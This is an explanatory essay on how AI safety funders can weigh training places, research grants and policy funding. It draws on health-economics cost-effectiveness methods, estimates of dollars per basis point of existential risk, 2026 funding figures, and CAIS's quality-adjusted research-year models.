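# How AI safety funders can value one more alignment researcher against research grants and policy work

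## The choice a safety funder faces

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems, including existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or some equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Alignment research is the technical part of the field that works on getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend, and on noticing when they don't. An alignment researcher might study the computations inside a model to learn why it gives false answers, or test whether training that makes a model honest in one setting keeps it honest in another. Other people in AI safety protect models from theft, measure dangerous abilities, or work out what rules developers should follow.

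AI companies pay for a good deal of this work. Much of the rest depends on philanthropy from a handful of foundations, donor advisers and rich individuals. These funders have to decide what one more alignment researcher is worth compared with what else the same money would buy.

### Three ways to spend the money

A funder can pay to train someone new, for instance by funding one more place at MATS, a program in which newcomers spend about three months on a research project under an experienced mentor. Someone who would otherwise have done something else might then become an alignment researcher.

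A safety funder can also pay someone who already does the research. The Long-Term Future Fund makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals, independent researchers and new projects. A typical grant would cover a researcher's salary and computing costs for a year while they finish a line of work.

A funder can instead support policy work. A foundation might pay a think tank to draft rules on how developers must report accidents. In a larger and more political example, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards and backs candidates who support them. Anthropic presents the gift as a way to draw more attention to the policy debate. The gift came from a company, not a foundation, and a policy group's tax status restricts who can pay for what, but both kinds of funding are meant to change what governments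 require.

### From money to reduced risk

All three options rely on roughly the same steps. Money pays for people, they do work, developers or governments adopt some of it, and adoption lowers the risk. The options start at different steps. A training place helps someone become a researcher, so all the later steps still have to happen. A research grant goes to someone who is already a researcher, so the work starts almost at once, but the grant covers only a year of it, while a successful trainee may stay in the field for a decade. Policy money mostly goes directly toward adoption, and it depends on somebody having done the research needed to write a sensible rule.

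Here is the chain with illustrative numbers, none of them estimates of anything real. A funder gives $1 million to a training program, which adds five researchers to the field. Each produces two solid results over the next five years, so there are ten. Developers adopt one result in twenty, which gives an expected half of an adopted result. Each adopted result lowers the probability of existential catastrophe by a tenth of a basis point, where a basis point of risk is one hundredth of a percentage point of that probability. Then:

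5 × 2 × 1/20 × 0.1 = 0.05 basis points

The arithmetic is simple, but the inputs are uncertain. If the estimates of the adoption rate and the effect of each adoption could each be three times too high or too low, the answer could be anywhere from about 0.006 to 0.45 basis points. That is an eighty-fold range, even if the funder knows the first two numbers exactly.

A funder can see where its money went within days or months. It can count the people who finish a program when the program ends, and find out a year or two later how many of them work in the field. Papers and software take from a few months to a couple of years to appear. Adoption is harder to track and to credit to a particular grant. A new law is public, but it may take years to pass, and many groups will have pushed for it. A developer may adopt a safety method quickly without disclosing it, or might have invented the same method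 itself.

Nobody can observe the last link, the change in the risk of catastrophe. Suppose a grant lowers that risk from 10.00% to 9.99%. Whether or not a catastrophe then happens, funders can't tell from the outcome if the grant helped, because there is only one history and no control group. So they judge grants by the early links, which favors work that produces results quickly. A training program can report a headcount after three months, while a policy group may have nothing to report for years and still be the better buy.

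### Marginal value, counterfactual impact and expected value

Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that 1,000 alignment researchers produce 500 useful results a year, an average of half a result each. A funding decision then brings in one more person, the marginal researcher, and the field's output rises to 500.2 results a year. The marginal researcher's value is 0.2 results a year, and a funder who used the average would overestimate it by a factor of 2.5.

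A new researcher may add less than the average because earlier researchers may have taken the more promising projects, and because the newcomer's mentor now has less time for everyone else. But a newcomer who can supervise five others may add far more than the average if the field is short of supervisors. In either case, the average describes researchers the field already has, and the next grant won't change how many of them there are.

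Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with a grant or program and what would have happened without it. Suppose a program has 40 places, and a year later 30 of the participants (75%) work in AI safety, but 21 of those 30 would have done so anyway, through a doctorate, a job at a lab or another program. The program's counterfactual impact is then nine researchers, or a bit under a quarter of a researcher per place. Anyone can check how many participants work in AI safety, but the number who would have done so anyway is a guess, and most of the answer depends on it.

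Expected value deals with results that may or may not come. It is the sum of each possible result multiplied by its probability. Imagine a research grant with a 50% chance of lowering risk by 0.1 basis points, and a policy grant of the same size with a 2% chance of lowering it by 5 basis points. The research grant has an expected value of 0.05 basis points and the policy grant 0.1, so the policy grant is twice as good, though it fails 49 times out of 50. (These numbers are illustrative too.)

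A funder who accepts this reasoning has a hard time learning from experience. If the true chance of success were 0.2% rather than 2%, the policy grant would be five times worse than the research grant. Over 50 such grants, the funder would have about a 64% chance of seeing at least one success if the 2% figure was right, and about a 10% chance if the 0.2% figure was. Fifty failures in a row would be decent evidence for the lower figure but far from conclusive, and few funders will make 50 comparable policy grants.

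A single expression holds all three ideas:

value of a grant = P(catastrophe without the grant) − P(catastrophe with the grant)

This measure is counterfactual because it subtracts the probability without the grant from the probability with it. It is marginal because both probabilities include everything else in the world, so the difference is what this one grant adds to what already exists. Each probability also averages over all the ways things could go, as an expected value does.

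### The money in 2026

How much the next grant adds depends on how much money is already there, and that amount grew quickly in 2026. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest funder. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, as much as in all of 2025. A count of the public grants in its two relevant funds gives a higher figure for 2025, about $400 million over 226 grants, probably because the two totals cover slightly different work.

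The other large funders are a mixed group. Longview Philanthropy advises major donors and steers their money. The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) valued the foundation's 26% stake in the company at about $130 billion. Macroscopic Ventures is a Swiss nonprofit that also invests for profit. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

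| Funder | AI safety giving, 2025 | Expected, 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351M to about $400M | over $1B | the funder's own projection |
| Longview Philanthropy | over $60M | about $350M | estimate: growth in its published total from January to June, doubled |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | about $250M | estimate: part of a $1B pledge for all causes |
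| Macroscopic Ventures | about $30M | about $100M | the funder's stated plan |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | about $35M | about $30M | midpoint of an announced $20M to $40M |

Smaller funders add perhaps $60 million in 2026, bringing the total to about $1.8 billion, compared with somewhat over half a billion in 2025. Both totals are rough. Some of these organisations give money to each other, so a small amount is counted twice, and the Longview figure is extrapolated from the first half of the year.

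The OpenAI Foundation's figure is the least certain. Fortune (2026) reported in March that the foundation had pledged to grant $1 billion over the following year, across everything it funds. Its "AI resilience" program covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people as well as the safety of models, so how much of the program counts as AI safety depends partly on how the term is defined.

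Grant sizes also differ widely, which affects what each funder can buy. Coefficient Giving's public grants in 2025 averaged about $1.8 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's about $390,000. On Manifund, an open platform where individual grantmakers make independent decisions, the average was about $26,000. So the largest funder pays for a whole cohort or policy team, and will rarely weigh one training place against one researcher's salary. The value of one more researcher enters its decision as a price per head.

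### The Anthropic pledges

A much larger sum may be coming. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at $83 each, which put a market price on several charitable commitments of its stock. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reviews their terms.

Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, 5% of the total, into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. They were worth about $74 billion on November 23. Employees have also pledged stock worth about $23 billion, according to an estimate from the news site TechCrunch. Anthropic matches each share pledged with three shares for longer-serving staff and one for newer staff, which would add roughly $53 billion. TechCrunch put the fund, the employee pledges and the match together at $156 billion, assuming a share price of about $95. The same shares come to $136 billion at the $83 offer price, and Canelakes put them at about $144 billion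 at the November 23 closing price of $87.64.

Anthropic's seven co-founders have separately promised to give away 80% of their own equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price. In its filing for the share sale, Anthropic calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders haven't decided when they will give or to whom. Some Anthropic staff have signed the Giving What We Can pledge, a public promise to donate at least 10% of their income, which isn't legally binding either.

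Little of this can be sold or donated yet. According to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), directors, staff and former staff other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day. Further blocks of 300 to 350 million shares can be sold from December 15, January 5, January 19 and February 2, and about 1.7 billion more after the company reports its annual results. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. The restrictions last up to 180 days, until mid-May, for most holders and up to a year for the founders, who can sell part of their stock after about 180 days. Even after the restrictions end, donors can delay funding charities by putting their shares in a donor-advised fund, which gives them the tax deduction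 immediately but sets no deadline for passing the money on to a working charity.

It is unclear how much of the money will reach AI safety. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) lists large gifts to traditional nonprofits, direct payments to particular populations and help for workers displaced by AI as possible uses of the fund. The company keeps its safety research in-house and rules out spending the fund's Anthropic stock on lobbying or political giving, so the stock can't fund some policy work. The employees' money looks more promising for safety groups, but some groups will refuse part of it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it refuses money from AI companies and their executives (*Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*).

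Still, if just 1% of the employees' pledges and the company's match went to AI safety, that would be about $760 million, more than the whole field received from these funders in 2025. The money would be hard to spend well, since the field is already short of grantmakers.

The prospect of more money already affects decisions. In a post described by Transformer, Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting biological threats, argued that if a lot of money is about to reach the causes a donor cares about, the donor's own dollars do more good before it arrives than after. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, said in July that the organization wanted "to spend faster in response to these trends". The risk is that the money doesn't come. Several nonprofits had planned around grants from the FTX Foundation's Future Fund when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed in 2022, and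 some had to return money they had already received. Anthropic's stock is backed by a real business, so similar clawbacks are unlikely, but a funder that spends all its money in 2026 because it expects more is relying on pledges that donors can revoke.

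## Cost per outcome in health economics and philanthropy

However much money they have, AI safety funders need a way to compare a training place with a research grant or a policy team. Health services have made similar comparisons for decades, because one budget has to pay for treatments that do different kinds of good, such as hip replacements and cancer drugs. Health economists measure every benefit in a common unit, calculate what each extra unit costs, and set the most the health service will pay for one. Charities that work on global poverty have adopted the method, and a few people have tried to extend it to existential risk.

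### Quality-adjusted life years

The usual unit is the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which equals one year of life in perfect health. Years in worse health count for less:

QALYs = years lived × quality of life in those years (1 = perfect health, 0 = death)

A policy that gives two people one extra year of life each, at half of full quality, is worth one quality-adjusted life year (QALY). This example comes from the Regulatory Policy Committee's *How should Government choose between different life-saving policy options?* (2025).

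The quality weights come from surveys. NICE, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, appraises treatments for the health service in England. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE medicines thresholds* describes NICE's standard questionnaire, which covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety or depression. Each has three possible answers, which gives 243 possible states of health. A formula from the early 1990s gives each state a weight based on the views of the British public. NICE is moving to five possible answers and a newer formula, which will change how treatments compare with one another.

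The Regulatory Policy Committee points out that QALYs can undervalue treatments for disabled or older people, because these patients may never reach perfect health however well the treatment works. But without QALYs, funders would have to compare hip replacements with cancer drugs by intuition.

### The cost of the next unit

The incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER) is the extra cost of one option over another, divided by its extra benefit:

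ICER = (cost of A − cost of B) / (benefit of A − benefit of B)

Suppose a new drug costs £30,000 more per patient than the existing one and gives each patient 1.5 more QALYs (illustrative numbers). Its ICER is £20,000 per QALY. Whether that is a good buy depends on the threshold, the most the health service will pay for one QALY. Net benefit puts the threshold into the sum:

net benefit = threshold × extra benefit − extra cost

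At a threshold of £25,000, the drug's net benefit is £25,000 × 1.5 − £30,000 = £7,500 per patient. Dividing by the threshold gives its net health benefit, 0.3 QALYs. *Avoiding opportunity cost neglect in cost-effectiveness analysis for health technology assessment* defines net health benefit as the health gained in excess of the health given up elsewhere. For a drug that costs more and is more effective, the net benefit is positive exactly when the ICER is below the threshold. In other cases, net benefit is easier to work with because a negative ICER can mean either a cheaper, more effective drug or a more expensive, less effective one.

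Both formulas use differences between options, and a funder who uses averages instead can make a serious mistake. In an illustrative case, a program yields 20 units of benefit on a budget of $1 million and 25 units on $2 million, and the funder will pay at most $100,000 per unit. The larger budget averages $80,000 per unit, which is under the threshold, but the second $1 million adds only 5 units, at $200,000 each.

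| Budget | Units | Average cost per unit | Cost of each unit added by the last $1M | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1M | 20 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $1M |
| $2M | 25 | $80,000 | $200,000 | $0.5M |

The larger program averages $80,000 per unit, which is below the funder's threshold of $100,000 and is the figure a charity would normally put in its annual report. But the second million buys only five units, at $200,000 each. The same money would have bought ten units elsewhere at the threshold.

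### Where a threshold comes from

One way to set a threshold is to ask what society would pay for another year of healthy life. The British Treasury does this in the Green Book, its manual for appraising public spending, and values a QALY at £70,000 in 2020–21 prices. Healthcare Economist's *Does the UK use 15000, 30000 or a 70000 per QALY* (2024) puts that at about £82,500 after inflation. In 2024, the health department used the £70,000 figure to value the health benefits of raising the legal age for buying tobacco, and arrived at £417 million.

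The National Health Service (NHS) has a fixed budget, so when it pays for a new drug, some other patients get less care. The drug's cost per QALY should therefore be compared with what the NHS spends to produce a QALY through the care it would cut. Claxton, Martin and colleagues (2015) tried to estimate that figure to work out where NICE's threshold should be. They looked at how much local health bodies in England spent on each of 23 categories of care, estimated how death rates varied with spending, and converted the differences into QALYs. Their central estimate was £12,936 per QALY, with an 89% probability that the true figure was under £20,000. If they are right, a drug bought at £30,000 per QALY takes about 2.3 QALYs from other patients for every one it provides.

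Economists have argued about this estimate ever since. In a critique, the Office of Health Economics, a research organization, accepts that the threshold should equal what the budget displaces but disputes the number. Sampson and Cookson go further in a 2024 paper quoted by Healthcare Economist, arguing that such an estimate is at best weak evidence about the health service's past performance and not enough to guide future decisions.

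NICE's threshold came from neither method. For most of its history the range was £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY, which came from deliberation rather than data, according to Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues (2026) in *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative*. The government has since raised the range for standard appraisals of medicines to £25,000 to £35,000, effective April 1, 2026, according to *NICE committee decisions and reasoning around acceptable ICERs*. Committees still have some discretion to go beyond it. For ultra-rare diseases, NICE uses £100,000 to £300,000.

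The increase followed trade negotiations in which the US government pressed for higher drug prices. Vallejo-Torres and colleagues cite an estimate that every extra £1 billion a year spent on new medicines would deprive other patients of nearly 120,000 QALYs. The drug industry's trade body estimates that 15,000 patients a year could benefit from the new range (Marshall, 2026, *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*). Both estimates could be true, but the patients who lose out are harder to count than those who get the new drugs, because they are spread across the whole health service and will never know they were affected.

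A philanthropic funder's cost-per-outcome threshold, like the NHS's, depends on what else its money could buy, whatever the funder thinks a good outcome is worth in principle.

### How GiveWell uses the method

GiveWell, which recommends grants in global health and poverty, uses moral weights to compare programs that save lives with programs that raise incomes. These weights are explicit judgments of how much one kind of benefit is worth in terms of another. One unit of value is the good done by doubling the consumption of a person who lives on $2.15 a day. GiveWell (2026) estimates that giving poor people cash produces about 0.003 units per dollar, or one unit for roughly $330, counting only the increase in what they can consume. GiveWell uses this figure as its benchmark and rates other programs as multiples of it.

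GiveWell sets a funding bar, the lowest multiple of the benchmark at which it will make a grant. The bar has been 6 times the benchmark since at least May 2026, so a grant has to produce a unit of value for about every $56 spent. If averting a child's death were worth 100 units (an illustrative weight), a program would meet the bar by averting one death for every $5,600.

Most of the judgment goes into deciding how far to trust the evidence. A program may work worse in a new country than it did in the original study, so staff estimate how likely the effect is to carry over. Suppose a trial implies 12 times the benchmark, and analysts apply illustrative discounts of 30% for the new setting and then 20% of the remainder for the trial's small size. The result is 6.7 times the benchmark, just enough to pass. If both discounts were 30%, the result would be 5.9 and the program would fail. GiveWell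 calls its numbers "extremely rough" and relies heavily on other factors, such as an organization's track record, when two estimates are close.

The bar depends on the budget. GiveWell sets it at the level where it expects to be able to fund everything it finds above the bar. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) explains that the organization cut the bar from 8 to 6 this year because it expected more money. GiveWell thinks the cut may lead to about $90 million in grants that it would not otherwise have made.

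The bar can also be well below the average. In 2025, the bar was 8 times the benchmark, while the average dollar GiveWell granted did about 16 times as much good as the benchmark. A donor who took 16 as the value of an extra dollar would have overestimated it by about a factor of two, because the best programs were already funded and the extra dollar would go to something nearer the bar. Coefficient Giving uses the same reasoning to decide how much to give through GiveWell. It expected its 2026 funding to bring the value of GiveWell's last dollar roughly level with Coefficient Giving's own bar.

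### Dollars per basis point

For existential risk, the equivalent of cost per QALY is cost per basis point of risk reduction. The illustrative training grant described earlier cost $1 million and lowered risk by 0.05 basis points, or $20 million per basis point.

Most discussion of what that price should be goes back to one forum thread, which the researcher Linch Zhang started in November 2021: *How many EA 2021 USDs would you trade off against a 0.01% chance of existential catastrophe?* ("EA" is effective altruism, the movement many of these funders come from.) Zhang was comfortable funding work at about $100 million per basis point (0.01 percentage points) of risk reduction if the estimate was solid, and would go to around $300 million if the grant was urgent. At $1 billion, Zhang leaned against funding the work for now but thought research into it was worthwhile. Zhang would not fund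 it at prices far above $10 billion.

These figures are less certain than they look. Zhang got the first one by working backward from a single unnamed project that people had recently become willing to fund. Someone else in the thread reached $34 million to $340 million by assuming how good a particular fund's grants were and solving for the price, but called this method wrong. Zhang then used the $100 million to $1 billion range in *.01% Fund*, a proposal for a new funding agency. In September 2022, Zhang added a note to both posts saying that the numbers were off-the-cuff and expressing worry that people would rely on them too much.

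Nuño Sempere's *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (2026) collects these and other figures and adds some of his own. He wrote it for SoGive, a charity evaluator, some years before publishing it in July 2026.

| Author | Date | Price per basis point | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ajeya Cotra, Open Philanthropy | before November 2021 | $20B | a conservative estimate for one kind of pandemic research |
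| Zhang | November 2021 | $100M to $1B | judgment, from one project |
| "Khorton", a forum user | 2021 | $3.5B | 7 billion people × 0.01% × $5,000 to save a life |
| Sempere | 2021 | $70B or more | the same, with future people included at a 5% discount |
| Sempere, for SoGive | published 2026 | $5.4M | all the money for reducing the risk ÷ all the risk |
| Sempere, for SoGive | published 2026 | about $3B | the largest project humanity could mount ÷ all the risk |

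The figures in the table range from $5.4 million to $70 billion, a factor of about 13,000, mostly because the authors answer different questions. Khorton's figure is what a basis point is worth if a life is worth $5,000, the cost of saving one through a good health charity. Sempere's $5.4 million is closer to what funders could afford to pay. He assumed that the people trying to reduce existential risk had $3 billion to $15 billion between them and faced a total risk of 7% to 30%, then estimated how much they could spend per basis point if they wanted to remove all of it. Funders should be eager to pay for anything that costs less than that. He got his $3 billion figure by imagining up to 100 million people working for decades. It is useful for ruling out bad ideas, because a grant that costs more than that per basis point is probably a waste.

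Sempere explains the difference with headphones. A good pair is worth at least $6,000 to him, but he can buy an excellent pair for under $500, so paying $6,000 would be silly. He suspects that funders have often confused the two numbers and overvalued projects as a result.

### Jones's calculation for AI risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones starts from the value of roughly $10 million per life that US agencies use when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual output per person ($85,000). For comparison, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to limit a disease that killed around 0.3% of those at risk.

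What people would pay to remove the whole risk doesn't settle how much to spend, since the money may not remove much of it. Jones first combines the two considerations in a short formula:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here s is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk, and V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. With η at 0.01, a 1% risk and V at 180, the right-hand side is 0.018, which suggests spending about 1.8% of GDP.

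Jones's full model assumes diminishing returns to spending. In the baseline, a one-off 1% risk of extinction arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter. The baseline gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly drawn inputs. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, mostly because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. Growiec and Prettner similarly argue in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) that society should give up at least 10% of consumption a year to avoid the risk, even at very low estimates of it.

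A hand calculation with inputs like these shows that heavy spending isn't worth the money. Spending a full year of GDP costs $85,000 per person and lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000 at $10 million a life. The first dollars do more than the average, but not enough to cover their cost. The model seems to support heavy spending only because it measures the value of life in years of consumption but counts ten years of spending as one. The short formula has the same flaw, and correcting it for a ten-year period lowers its result from 1.8% of GDP to about 0.18%.

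That is still around $50 billion a year for the United States, compared with the roughly $1.8 billion that AI safety funders expect to give in 2026. So the case that society spends too little still holds after the correction, if Jones's figure for η is about right. Jones offers the figure as plausible, but no measurement supports it.

A funder couldn't set its bar from this calculation even if the calculation were perfect. At $10 million a life, one basis point is worth $1,000 to each American, or roughly $340 billion to the country. A foundation that used $340 billion as its bar would approve almost every proposal it received and soon run out of money, with no reason to think it had picked the good ones. Impatient_Longtermist (2025), in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude), read Jones as showing that spending should rise more than a thousandfold. A commenter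 replied that health charities save lives for about $5,000 each, some 2,000 times less than the value Jones uses. The reply is fair for a donor choosing between causes, but Jones was writing about what a government should do, so both figures can be right.

### What carries over to AI safety

Health economics starts from measured effects. Claxton and colleagues used death rates from across England, and GiveWell can usually take a trial result and discount it. A safety funder has no such figure for catastrophic risk, but it can still measure earlier steps, such as career changes. Sempere suggests that a fellowship could compare the applicants it barely accepted with those it barely rejected. This would tell the funder something about careers, though nothing directly about risk.

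The common unit is also less reliable. Zhang counts any catastrophe that permanently destroys more than half of the future's potential value, while Sempere's estimates consider only extinction, so their basis points aren't quite equivalent. Credit is also harder to divide. If a research grant produces a safety test and a policy grant gets it written into law, the whole reduction in risk could be credited to either grant, and a funder who credits it to both will count it twice. Sempere advises estimating intermediate outputs instead. One such output is research years weighted for quality, which work well enough for comparing two research programs. But a funder who wants to compare either program with a policy group still has to estimate how much risk a research year removes.

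A funder's bar also depends on the total budget. NICE kept the same basic range for about a quarter of a century, but AI safety giving has roughly tripled in a year and much more may follow. Sempere's $5.4 million bar assumed at most $15 billion for reducing existential risk. With illustrative inputs of $30 billion and a 15% risk, the same division would give $20 million per basis point. A bar from 2021 is close to useless now, and a funder setting one today has to guess how much money will be available in 2028.

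The reasoning about increments and displaced alternatives needs none of these assumptions. If a second million would buy five units from one grant and ten from another, the other grant is the better use of it, whatever the units are. Comparisons between similar grants are also more reliable than the absolute numbers. If the estimates for two research grants both depend on the same guess about how much an adopted result lowers risk, halving the guess halves both estimates and does not change their order. The estimate for a policy grant depends on other guesses, so its place in the ranking can change. Health economists routinely test how much such guesses matter by rerunning the model with random inputs and by estimating what better information would be worth, and a safety funder can use both methods.

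Even a rough price can rule out some proposals. With the uncertainty given earlier, the $1 million training grant costs anywhere from about $2 million to $180 million per basis point. If the bar is $100 million per basis point, the grant passes on the central estimate and fails at the pessimistic end, so a funder can't decide on price alone. A funder can much more easily turn down a proposal that costs $10 billion per basis point on its own assumptions.

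## Counting research years and discounting late ones

A funder can estimate quality-weighted research years more easily than changes in existential risk. In July 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, published a set of cost-effectiveness models it had commissioned that use this unit. The programs and prices in the models are now out of date, and CAIS had already closed one of the programs before publication. But a funder can still use the models to see which weights are needed to compare a student with a working researcher, and how much the answer depends on those weights.

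### The quality-adjusted research year

A quality-adjusted research year (QARY) is 2,000 hours of research done today by a research scientist of average ability for machine learning. The scientist is at peak productivity and works on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to stop people from fooling AI models with specially designed inputs. Other research counts for more or less than one QARY, depending on three weights.

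The first weight is for researcher type, with a professor counting as 10, a research scientist as 1, and an engineer or PhD student as 0.1. The second is for ability relative to the average, so a person whose hour is worth two average hours counts as 2. The third is for the topic's relevance. CAIS gave a weight of 10 to research on trojans, which are hidden behaviors that a particular input triggers in a model, and 0 to topics it thought had little to do with safety. Each weight is an exchange rate, so giving professors a 10 means being willing to trade ten hours of a research scientist's work for one hour of a professor's.

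The model multiplies these weights and adds up the results over 60 years:

QARYs per participant = researcher type × ability × sum over years of (research time × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI)

Productivity here is relative to the person's own peak. A program's benefit is its counterfactual impact in QARYs, and its cost-effectiveness is that benefit per million dollars of cost.

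*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* starts with a hypothetical program that spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. Each graduates in two years and has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist who then works on adversarial robustness for 58 years. Without the program, they would all work on topics with a relevance of 0. Before any time discount, each student adds 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs, so the group adds 11.6 and the program yields 58 QARYs per $1 million.

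The companion report, *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023), has a similar example with 100 existing researchers. A $100,000 program gives each of them a 1% chance of switching to adversarial robustness for 60 years. That adds only 0.6 QARYs per person, about half as many as for a student, but each person costs $1,000 rather than $20,000, so the program produces 600 QARYs per $1 million.

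### One program from start to finish

The best student program in the model was a $50,000 scholarship that paid stipends to undergraduates who had found safety research to work on. The published figures imply about 24 students at roughly $2,000 each. The model starts with the assumptions of the made-up example and replaces them a few at a time:

| Stage | QARYs added | QARYs per $1M |
|---|---|---|
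| Actual cost and number of students | 28 | 560 |
| Chances of a research career, and researcher type | 130 | 2,600 |
| Ability and relevance | 900 | 18,000 |
| Productivity, leaving AI, and time discount | 17 | 340 |

At the second stage, the model replaces the flat 2% with estimates of how likely a student is to pursue safety seriously, get into a top PhD program and land a research job. The chance of becoming a professor, which has a weight of 10, adds a lot to the estimate. The third stage multiplies the benefit by about seven, nearly all of it from relevance, because the students' average ability is about 1. The last stage divides the result by about 50, mainly because most of the research is many years away and the model discounts it heavily.

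So the final 17 QARYs come from large factors that happen to offset one another. If the relevance step were three times larger and the discount three times smaller, the same $50,000 would buy about 150 QARYs.

### From 4.7 to 29,000

The two reports cover seven real or representative programs, two hypothetical ones, and two baselines in which a funder simply pays a researcher to work on trojans.

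| Program | Cost | QARYs added | QARYs per $1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship (ten days and a scholarship for high school students) | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| MLSS (summer course for undergraduates) | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Baseline: PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Baseline: research scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
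| Undergraduate stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge (a prize contest) | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| NeurIPS safety workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Hypothetical cheaper workshop | $35,000 | 250 | 7,000 |
| Hypothetical prize for work on power aversion | $50,000 | 490 | 9,900 |
| NeurIPS safety social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

The social comes out about 6,000 times as cost-effective as the Atlas Fellowship, almost entirely because it cost less per person. The social cost about $15 per attendee, while Atlas cost roughly $80,000 per student, judging by the student count implied by the published figures. The benefit per person is roughly 0.4 QARYs for both.

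The model assigns each attendee of the social about as much extra safety research as a teenager who went through a ten-day fellowship with a scholarship, which is hard to believe. The attendee count is a very rough estimate of how many people stayed for more than five minutes. There is some logic to the comparison, because many attendees were professors and all of them could change their research at once, while the teenagers were years away from doing any. Still, a reader who went through the code was surprised that a social could add about half a research year per attendee.

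Even if the figure for the social is right, a funder couldn't spend $1 million at that rate. That would take about 190 socials, and there aren't that many conferences with large numbers of professors who haven't heard about AI safety. The professional-programs report makes a similar point about scale and recommends running several kinds of program if the budget is large.

### Which inputs were data

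The budgets were mostly based on programs that had recently run, and the attendance figures were based on them more roughly. Most of the other inputs were judgments. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* calls its assumptions "first-pass guesses" and explains that most of them came second-hand, after "a short moment of thought", and were then adjusted for consistency. The Atlas organizers were too busy to check the assumptions about their program, so the modelers leaned toward optimism where they were deeply unsure.

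Relevance matters most and has the weakest support. CAIS chose the weight for each topic, and people who ran the programs guessed how participants' topics would change. For the Trojan Detection Challenge, they guessed that half of the entrants' research was already about trojans (weight 10) and half was on topics with a weight of 0.1, for an average of 5.05. They also guessed that 2% of the research would move to trojans after the contest, raising the average to 5.15. That 0.1 increase, continued for years, accounts for most of the contest's benefit in the model. Nobody measured the 2% shift, and *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* concedes that guessing is "not a robust method" for such an important input. It recommends comparing participants' research records before and after a program with those of a control group.

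The topic weight can greatly change a program's estimated benefit. The hypothetical power-aversion prize is the same kind of contest with $15,000 less in prize money, but its topic, making AI systems averse to gaining power, has a weight of 100. Its estimated benefit is 490 QARYs, compared with 26 for the other contest. The student report says that two plausible views of relevance could produce final results that differ by a factor of 1,000. Sizeable changes to wages, fixed costs and job prospects affected the student programs' results far less.

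### Objections to the baselines

The baselines are the most important rows in the table for a funder choosing between training and research grants. Paying a scientist for a year yields 170 QARYs per $1 million, more than the student group but less than the stipends.

The model credits a single scientist with 84 research years in one year because it assumes that this scientist is ten times as able as the average researcher and that trojans are ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. Multiplying the two gives 100, which falls to 84 after discounting within the year and adjusting for slightly less than peak productivity. For the PhD student, the same 100 is multiplied by about 0.5 for productivity, 0.1 for researcher type, 5 for the number of years, and about 0.5 for the discount. That gives 12.5, and more exact inputs bring it below 9.

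One reader looked for the ability weight of 10 in the published code, found that every ability setting was 1, and asked where the 10 was. Nobody in the thread replied. Another reader couldn't tell how CAIS had estimated ability, or which inputs came from surveys and which from CAIS's own views.

The ability weight affects the ranking. Students in the model have an average ability of about 1, except PhD students in the student group, who have about 1.5. The student report justifies this on the grounds that researchers may turn out to differ by orders of magnitude, but nobody can confidently predict these differences while they are still students. The baseline scientist gets a 10 on the assumption that the funder can reliably pick unusually productive people. If the funder can't, and the scientist is average, the baseline falls from 170 to 17 QARYs per $1 million, and even the MLSS course,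 at 19, does slightly better than paying a scientist.

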